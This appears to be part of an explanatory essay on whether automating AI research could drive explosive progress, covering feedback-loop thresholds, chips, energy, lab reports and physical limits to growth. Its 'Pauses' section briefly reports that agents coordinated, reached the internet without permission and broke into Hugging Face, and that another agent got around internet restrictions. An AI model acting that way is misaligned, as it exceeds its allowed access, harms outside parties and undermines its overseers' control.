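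In a small-scale experiment published in July 2026, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars of spending. People cost more at first, roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain, but kept finding improvements for longer. The agents' results came from a single run, and later models may do better.

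Diagnosing failures seems to be harder for AI than speeding up working programs. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. If people have to find these faults, the time they take limits how quickly a company can turn AI-generated ideas into a better model.

### Chips and electricity

A company can relieve the shortage of computing power by buying more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to estimates in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, but the computing power used to train leading models has grown faster, at four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both trends continued, all the world's AI chips together could support roughly a quarter fewer of the largest training runs each year.

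Electricity and building sites are harder to scale up than software. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. In an illustration by Burtsev, going from human-level to far superhuman AI takes 100 times as much computing power. Building that capacity would take 18 years at his assumed growth of about 28% a year, or less than four at the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year if investment could keep up.

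Better AI can also speed up further AI progress through chips, because it earns money to buy them and can help design them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a chance of about 50% that better software alone could sustain acceleration, compared with about 65% for improvements in chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgements, but they suggest that chip production may be the most reliable source of continued acceleration, though it is slow because it requires building factories.

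### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues turned these arguments into a condition that companies could test. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Follow an improvement around the loop: better algorithms make a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the effort yields better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities along the way gives the strength of the whole loop. Progress in algorithms accelerates without any new people or chips if

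r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

They set r at 1, from the 3× estimate of efficiency growth. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Past models suggest a response of 6.5, so tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise the productivity of AI research by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

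Nobody has directly measured the strength of this loop. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scored 16 points lower. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087), which makes the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so the loop may be even weaker.

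Other published figures could reverse this result. If algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, the threshold drops to about 7% a point, and 9% is enough. The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in METR's November study would also reverse it, because over 16 points that gain is 15.5% a point, just above the original threshold. But METR gave those answers little weight, and the internal model behind them probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points. Over 20 points, it would be only about 12% a point.

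Another formula in the same paper gives more reason for scepticism. It estimates the middle term by multiplying the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by a measure of the extent to which better models can replace additional copies. Older studies put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and no company publishes this share.

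In a METR note about the paper, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe their calibration as very loose and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". One reason for caution is that the benefit of each ECI point appears to be rising. An average over the past two years is little help in predicting a threshold that AI might cross next year.

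### A singularity within six years

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more dramatic result. In its simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The economist Basil Halperin is an author of both papers, so the contrast comes more from different questions than from rival schools of thought.

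The most important assumption is full automation. Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. Davidson and colleagues asked what would happen once software research no longer needed people, and their figure of six years doesn't include the time needed to reach that point. Someone could accept both results and still think full automation is 30 years away.

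They also include feedback that the 15% calculation leaves out. In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Suppose that one unit of progress in software leads to 0.7 further units in software and 0.4 in chips, and that one unit in chips leads to 0.7 in chips and 0.4 in software. Neither field could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1, but together they could, because each unit leads to 1.1 more. Burtsev finds the same effect among companies that learn from one another, so measuring each laboratory separately could miss an acceleration in the industry as a whole.

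This may explain why automating just 5% of other work can matter. If r for software is close to 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, fully automated software research would be near the threshold, and a small contribution from automating other work would be enough to cross it. If r is 0.4, that contribution would have to be much larger.

Davidson and colleagues argue that hard-to-automate tasks don't overturn the result as long as automation advances fast enough. The same condition separates explosive from moderate growth in models of the whole economy. There is barely any data to test whether AI research meets it, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which research tasks will stay difficult for AI or how much they would slow the rest.

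### What the laboratories report

Chan and colleagues report that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Leading means doing the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic produced this estimate itself, using its own models to rate the work. Even if the estimate is accurate, it implies only a modest speed-up so far. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast.

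The company also reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR's newer figure of 1.9, which METR itself doubted, is close to twofold. A near-doubling would be a large speed-up by historical standards, but it would take several more generations of models to establish whether the rate will keep rising.

OpenAI's figures, such as its three days of agent work for each day of human work, mostly measure how much AI it uses. In July OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, so part of the growth reflects a very low starting point. In September the company reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully, so some of the human workday goes to helping the agents.

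Ramez Naam, who had argued in 2014 that each better mind would be harder to design, asked in a September 2026 essay where the intelligence explosion was. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, despite rapid growth in the use of its agents. Flat results are consistent with AI doing more and more of the easy work while the difficult parts limit the overall speed. They are also consistent with the early stage of a supercritical loop in Burtsev's model, when the feedback is still too weak to distinguish from ordinary progress. They are stronger evidence against an explosion under way in 2026 than against one in 2028.

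Surveys of staff are the weakest of these measures. Technical workers who answered a METR survey in early 2026 put their gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the answers from Anthropic. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. Measures that depend less on opinion also show AI improving. In a comparison that Anthropic also ran itself, Claude was tested against the company's researchers at choosing what to do next in a project. The model tested in April 2026 made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025.

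### Pauses

In 2026, companies also deliberately slowed their own research. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test began to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. In late September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

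These pauses were voluntary, but their cause may grow as AI becomes more capable. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over more of the research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. They also warn that recent models have become harder to oversee. If more capable agents cause more serious incidents, checking and containing those agents could take up a growing part of each development cycle.

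A single two-week pause delays progress by about two weeks. A compulsory wait before each new model is allowed to help with research, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed, has a much larger effect when progress is fast. Suppose each generation of AI doubles a gain, which is the most Burtsev's model allows when R is 2. With a six-month cycle, the gain grows fourfold in a year, and a three-month wait reduces this to about 2.5-fold. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, the gain would grow about 4,000-fold in a year without the wait and 8-fold with it. With the same one-month cycle and Anthropic's own 14-day wait, it would grow about 300-fold.

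A required three-month wait would slow only the companies that followed the rule. A company that ignored it would gain little over its rivals at today's pace, but an enormous amount once development cycles lasted a month. Companies would therefore be most tempted to break the rule when it slowed AI the most.

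## Physical ceilings and the end of exponential curves

The laws of physics are the one limit on Amodei's list that he treated as absolute, since people can't change them as they can change rules or build faster instruments. Progress can't be unbounded in the most literal sense, with technology becoming infinite at a fixed date as it does in the equations for explosive growth, because people can reach only a finite amount of matter and energy. Progress could still go on forever, however slowly. It could also be unbounded for practical purposes, if its ceiling were so high that nobody now alive would notice it.

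A ceiling limits how far technology can go but not how fast it gets there. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats these as separate questions. If the ceiling is a million times today's level, it is about 20 doublings away. Reaching it would take about 700 years at 2% growth a year, or 20 years at one doubling a year. On an S-shaped curve that starts at 2% a year, the amount gained each year would keep rising for about 690 years, until technology was halfway to the ceiling. A distant ceiling therefore leaves room for a very long acceleration, but it doesn't guarantee fast progress. Medicine, for example, may be far from any physical ceiling and still advance no faster than its trials allow.

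### Four centuries to the boiling point

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy projected the growth of the world's energy use. Energy use has typically grown by 2–3% a year over the past century, and his earlier version, *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011), put American growth since 1650 at 2.9% a year. He chose 2.3% for the projection because it multiplies energy use by ten every 100 years. At that rate, starting from today's 18 terawatts, people would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 400 years, the Sun's entire output in about 1,300, and the output of every star in the galaxy in about 2,400, even though light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

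Heat would become a problem sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal or from nuclear fusion, and the Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space. Murphy set the heat coming in equal to the heat going out, which gives the average surface temperature t years after 2000:

T = [(F(1 − a) + p × 10^(t/100)) / 4B]^(1/4) + 33.

T is in kelvin. F is the strength of sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre, and a is the share the Earth reflects, about 0.29. Human energy use in 2000 is p, about 0.11 watts per square metre of the Earth's cross-section. B is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and the 33 degrees stand for the natural greenhouse effect. The formula gives these values:

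| Year | Energy use (terawatts) | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 140 | 0.07°C |
| 2200 | 1,400 | 0.7°C |
| 2300 | 14,000 | 7°C |
| 2400 | 140,000 | 54°C |

If energy use kept growing at the same rate, the average temperature would reach the boiling point of water around 2430. Murphy uses this to show that the trend must end, not to forecast the temperature, and he notes that growth in energy use has already slowed over the past 50 years.

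Even if better technology cut the heat from each unit of energy tenfold, it would postpone the date by only a century. Solar panels add less heat than other sources, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. But by a formula in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), even perfect black panels would add heat equal to about 30% of the energy they supplied, because they absorb light that the Earth would otherwise reflect. Slower growth would postpone the date further. Balbi and Lingam estimate that if energy use grows about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. Moving industry into space would avoid this heating, but the Sun's output would still limit growth.

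### Growth without more energy

The economy can grow without using more energy if each unit of energy produces more value. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, split the growth of energy use into three parts:

energy growth = population growth + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy.

From 1965 to 2020, energy use grew by 2.07% a year. Population grew by 1.54% a year and income per person by 1.73%, while the energy used per unit of income fell by 1.2%. If population stopped growing and the other two rates stayed the same, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year. At that rate, Abbot and Malani expect the Earth to become uninhabitable in 1,500 to 2,000 years, though their formula gives about 1,300 to 1,400. If population stayed constant and income per person grew by 1.2% a year, energy use would not have to rise.

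If energy use stops growing, the economy can keep growing only if output per unit of energy rises forever. Murphy argues that part of the past rise came from more efficient machines, which have little room left to improve. Electric motors, for example, already turn 80–90% of their energy into motion. Further gains would have to come from activities that use few resources, such as counselling or trading art. Suppose that half the economy depends on physical resources, that their supply stops growing, and that the economy still grows tenfold each century. The physical half would shrink to 5% of the total after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would cost almost nothing relative to people's incomes, even though everyone would still need them and nobody could produce more. Murphy finds this absurd and expects their prices to stop falling relative to incomes, which would end growth.

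A necessity can shrink to a tiny share of spending, as farming has in the United States, where it produces about 1% of GDP. But American farmers also came to produce far more food, while Murphy holds the supply fixed. As with tasks that resist automation, the outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. A fixed supply of physical goods limits total output only if σ is below 1. Murphy in effect assumes it is, which seems right for food, but nobody can measure how people will trade off goods that don't exist yet.

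### More than a world economy per atom

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a similar argument about matter. At 2% annual growth, the world economy would double about every 35 years. Karnofsky calculates that after 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Dividing a high estimate of the galaxy's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom gives about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. Each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's, and nobody could have left the galaxy by then to get more atoms.

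No physical law limits how many dollars an atom can be worth. GDP measures what people will pay, and a painting can be worth more than a shipload of steel. Karnofsky responds to this objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* with a deliberately extravagant case. He imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a year in which every second is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that value in about 9,150 years. If growth continued for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become 20 billion times better.

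Karnofsky says his argument for a limit to growth isn't a proof. He assumes that growth means a real increase in what people value, and that a given amount of matter can hold only a limited amount of it. The second assumption is very plausible, but the size of the limit is unknown. His argument also allows for explosive growth before growth reaches the limit. If the limit were one present-day economy per atom in the galaxy, today's economy could double about 232 times. That would take 232 years at one doubling a year, and less than 20 years at one a month.

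### The cost of erasing a bit

Computing has a more precise limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after someone resets it to 0 it has only one. This lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T that takes heat of at least

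E = kT ln 2.

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A colder computer would need less, but its refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved.

Ordinary chips constantly erase bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, and the gate does not record which one.

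According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin processors can perform 2 × 10²¹ operations a second on 4-bit numbers. That is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. Combining two 4-bit numbers into one discards at least four bits, or perhaps five with the intermediate steps. For five bits, the minimum energy is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Current machines use about 3.5 million times as much.

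Current types of chip can close only a small part of this gap. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as NVIDIA's H100, give or take a factor of about five. Much of the gap would remain because storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy, each operation switches at least 30 transistors, and the chip has to charge the wires between them. Since 2000, efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years and a 3.5-million-fold gain about 59.

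Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy. Ho and colleagues leave such designs out of their estimate because they are very hard to build.

### How far AI could go

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) combines limits of this kind. It measures progress in effective computing power, better algorithms included, and estimates how much each source of progress could still add:

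| Source of progress | Remaining room |
|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² |
| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | 10⁶ |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | 10⁵ |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | 10¹⁴ |

Multiplied together, these factors allow a 10²³-fold increase on Earth and a 10³²-fold increase with the whole Sun. Even if effective computing power only kept growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it does now, AI developers would reach the limit on Earth in 23 years and the Sun's in 32, both within a human lifetime.

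The software figure is the least certain, and Forethought calls the whole exercise a rough research note. It assumes that a person learns with about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime, and that training GPT-6, which didn't yet exist, would take 10²⁹. If an operation in a chip is as useful as one in a brain, software could improve 100,000-fold by matching how efficiently people learn. Forethought then multiplies this by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ to account for better teaching material and better algorithms than the brain's, though nobody has tested either step.

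The Earth-based energy figure requires capturing about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy does now. Even with perfect solar panels, the formulas from Murphy and from Balbi and Lingam imply that this would warm the planet by about 8°C. People would probably stop well short of that, or build the panels in space.

If ability grows only with the logarithm of computing power, even a 10²³-fold increase amounts to just 23 equal steps.

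### Price's forecast for science

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that science was approaching a ceiling. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he found that the number of journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early 18th century, as Pendlebury recounts in *Science's Go-Go Growth*. The New York Review of Books noted in its review that if such growth continued, there would be two scientists for every man, woman and child in the country within a century. Price concluded that science must follow an S-shaped curve, and he took the shortage of scientists and the unmanageable volume of papers as signs that the curve had begun to bend.

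Price was right that scientists can't outnumber people, but he couldn't use that limit to predict when the number of papers would level off, because each scientist can write more of them. Decades later, Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim found that the number of papers still seemed to be growing exponentially, according to an excerpt published by Digital Scholarship. *Publication growth in science* notes that researchers have proposed several other models since Price's, but none of them is generally accepted.

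### Why early data can't locate the ceiling

Price's difficulty is a general one. On an S-shaped curve with ceiling K, the percentage growth rate is g = k(1 − A/K), where A is the current level and k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. Solving for the ceiling gives

K = A / (1 − g/k).

Early on, g is almost equal to k, so the formula divides by a number close to zero and a small error in measuring growth becomes a huge error in K. The table shows what a forecaster would conclude after misjudging g/k by 0.05 in either direction:

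| Share of the ceiling reached | True ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 10 to infinite |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 to 20 |
| 25% | 4 | 3.3 to 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

When growth has reached only 5% of its ceiling, a forecaster can't rule out that there is no ceiling. By the midpoint, the forecaster can estimate the ceiling well if growth follows the assumed curve, but half the growth has already happened.

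*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Theodore Modis, 2026) has the same problem. Modis listed 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI, which he dated to 2023. He assumed that all were equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds times the years until the next one. The complexity each adds is therefore inversely proportional to that gap. For the Internet, which he dated to 1995, the gap is 28 years.

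Modis fitted a bell-shaped curve, the slope of an S-curve, to the first 13 milestones. The curve peaks at milestone 13.71, so he concluded that AI is near the peak and that transformative change may soon slow. He expects the next milestone around 2050.

But the peak lies beyond the last milestone Modis fitted, and no gap in his list is longer than the one before it, so the downturn comes from the shape of the curve he chose. On average each gap is 2.2 times shorter than the last, and if that continued, the next milestone would arrive around 2036. The latest gaps have shrunk more slowly than average, which fits his view, but the gaps between classical thought and the Renaissance did too, and the pace picked up again afterwards. Merging two milestones or splitting one would also change the curve. Modis describes the method as approximate.

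### One curve after another

Kurzweil argues that when a technology reaches such a limit, a new one takes over. If each technology can improve 100-fold and a successor takes over every 13 years, overall performance doubles about every two years for as long as the series lasts. But if each successor takes twice as long to arrive as the one before, growth slows even though each limit is eventually passed.

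Computing offers evidence for both sides. Kurzweil's five approaches to computing followed one another, and AI chips have continued to improve. But a discussion of *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* lists several trends that have slowed greatly, including processor speeds, the cost of storage and computations per joule.

Lighting shows how a succession of improving technologies can reach a physical limit. Candles gave way to gas lamps, then to incandescent, halogen and fluorescent lamps, and then to LEDs. In Murphy's account, efficiency rose roughly tenfold a century, much as Kurzweil's argument would predict. LEDs are now within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. At the old pace, engineers would close that gap in about 50 years, and no new technology could then produce more white light from the same energy.
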